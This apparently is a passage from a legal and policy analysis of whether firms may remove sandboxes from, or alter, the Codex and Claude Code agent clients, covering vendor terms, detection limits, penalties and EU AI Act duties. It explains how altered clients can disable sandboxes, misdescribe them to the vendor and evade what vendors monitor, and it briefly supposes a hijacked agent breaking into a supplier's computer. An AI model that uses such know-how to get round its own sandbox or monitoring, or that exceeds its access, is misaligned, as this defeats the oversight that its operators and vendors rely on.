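OpenAI generally forbids customers from modifying software it supplies to run on their own machines. The *Service terms* make an exception for open-source components, whose licence rights override "some terms" of the agreement. OpenAI publishes the Codex command-line program under an open-source licence, so a developer may delete the sandbox from a copy.

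Connecting that copy to OpenAI's models may breach the agreement, because the ban on bypassing protective measures applies to use of the services. OpenAI doesn't specify which terms the open-source licence overrides. But the altered copy gives the agent only what the original already offers through its full-access option, and it would be odd if deleting the code broke the agreement when switching it off did not. The case for a breach is stronger if the developer also removes something that protects OpenAI, such as a log-in check.

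With Claude, a modified client is riskier. Anthropic prohibits providing access through unauthorized means, and its examples include services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or "misrepresent the product or client being used". A firm that alters a client only for its own staff could argue that it isn't providing access to anyone else. But if it passes the altered client off as the genuine Claude Code to use a subscription, it also risks breaching the ban on bypassing the log-in process.

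A firm can avoid most of this by writing its own harness and paying for model calls through the vendor's developer platform. OpenAI expressly grants business customers the right to build its services into their own applications. The firm's own harness may have no sandbox, in which case the firm hasn't removed or bypassed one.

Even if a program's licence allows every change to the code, an employer may require staff to use the original version. An altered client can bypass the administrator's locked settings, so a bookkeeper who installs one may break the firm's rules.

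### What the vendor can see of a local run

Even when an agent runs on the firm's own computer, the vendor's servers receive the whole conversation with the model. With Codex, that conversation normally includes a description of the sandbox and the writable folders, though an altered client could send a false description.

The vendor usually can't tell what the firm intended. If the agent opens client B's ledger, the ledger's contents reach the vendor as a tool result, but they look the same whether or not the bookkeeper wanted that file opened. The vendor may also see little of what a script does, since a script could change 50 files and return only the word "done".

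Claude Code tracks a run's spending on the customer's machine, so a run that costs $100 looks the same to Anthropic whether the bookkeeper set a $100 budget or no budget at all. If the run uses a session budget on Anthropic's own servers, Anthropic can see the amount and any change to it.

A vendor can more easily detect the use of several accounts, because it controls sign-up and counts usage. It could look for accounts that share a payment card or send nearly identical prompts. Even then it has to infer the purpose, since two branches of the same firm might produce the same pattern.

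Both vendors say they monitor for violations, and OpenAI's agreement lets it use customers' content to enforce its policies. Neither policy lists the signals the vendor looks for. Anthropic says that running into one of its automatic blocks isn't by itself evidence of a violation.

The employer often has better evidence than the vendor. It knows which folder it chose and who had permission to change the settings, and it can inspect the computer. The vendor would probably learn that an employee had bypassed a lock only if the employee asked the model for help or the employer reported it.

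### Penalties

Anthropic can warn a customer or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a usage policy violation. This threshold is lower than in 2024, when Anthropic reserved these penalties for cases where it learned of a violation.

Under OpenAI's June 2025 agreement for business customers, if one employee breaks the agreement, OpenAI can ask the firm to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it directly if the firm doesn't act promptly. It can also suspend the whole firm for violating the agreement or its policies. To terminate for a material breach, OpenAI must give written notice and allow 30 days to fix the breach.

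OpenAI can also suspend a customer that has broken no rule. The agreement allows this to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that "could reasonably result in a security risk". A hijacked agent with full access could qualify, even if that access was permitted. A suspension at the end of the month would stop all 200 of the firm's reconciliations, including those run in a sandbox.

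Breaking the restrictions can cost money as well. The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaches the restrictions loses that protection. The customer's total liability usually can't exceed what it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. That cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately getting round a limit, or to the customer's duty to cover third-party claims. If the firm's agent broke into a supplier's computer in violation of the agreement and the supplier sued OpenAI, the firm could owe far more than a year's fees.

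US government customers have the same restrictions but face lighter penalties. Their version of the agreement removes the duty to cover third-party claims. OpenAI can't suspend them merely for breaking the agreement, only where the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency.

Turning off a safety feature can cost a customer money even if it isn't a breach. OpenAI promises to cover business customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or didn't use "relevant" safety features or restrictions. A filter against copied text is plainly relevant to such a claim, but a directory limit normally isn't, because it doesn't affect whether the output was copied.

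OpenAI's warning that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access already appeared word for word in its *Usage policies* (2025). The company allows appeals against its policy decisions.

### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public case of a vendor punishing a customer for turning off a sandbox, widening an agent's folder access or raising its run budget. This is only weak evidence that vendors tolerate such changes, because vendors have little reason to announce suspensions and suspended firms may prefer not to disclose them.

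In the closest reported action, Anthropic's log-in restrictions stopped third-party harnesses from working, according to AI Hackers, an anonymous website that cites coverage by VentureBeat. The site isn't a strong source, but its account is consistent with Anthropic's rules on routing requests through consumer subscriptions and misrepresenting the client. The account doesn't indicate that Anthropic acted because those harnesses had weaker directory limits or budgets.

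### A legal duty to follow instructions

The law may require a customer to keep a limit even if the usage policy doesn't. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy a high-risk AI system to take suitable technical and organisational measures to use it according to its instructions. If those instructions require a sandbox, turning it off could break the law.

The duty hasn't started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

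Reconciling invoices isn't on the list, so the bookkeeping firm's current use of the agent probably falls outside the duty. If the firm began using the agent to assess whether individuals can repay a loan, it would need legal advice before December 2027. The firm might also take on the duties of the system's provider, such as writing the instructions for use, because it would be adapting a general agent to that purpose.
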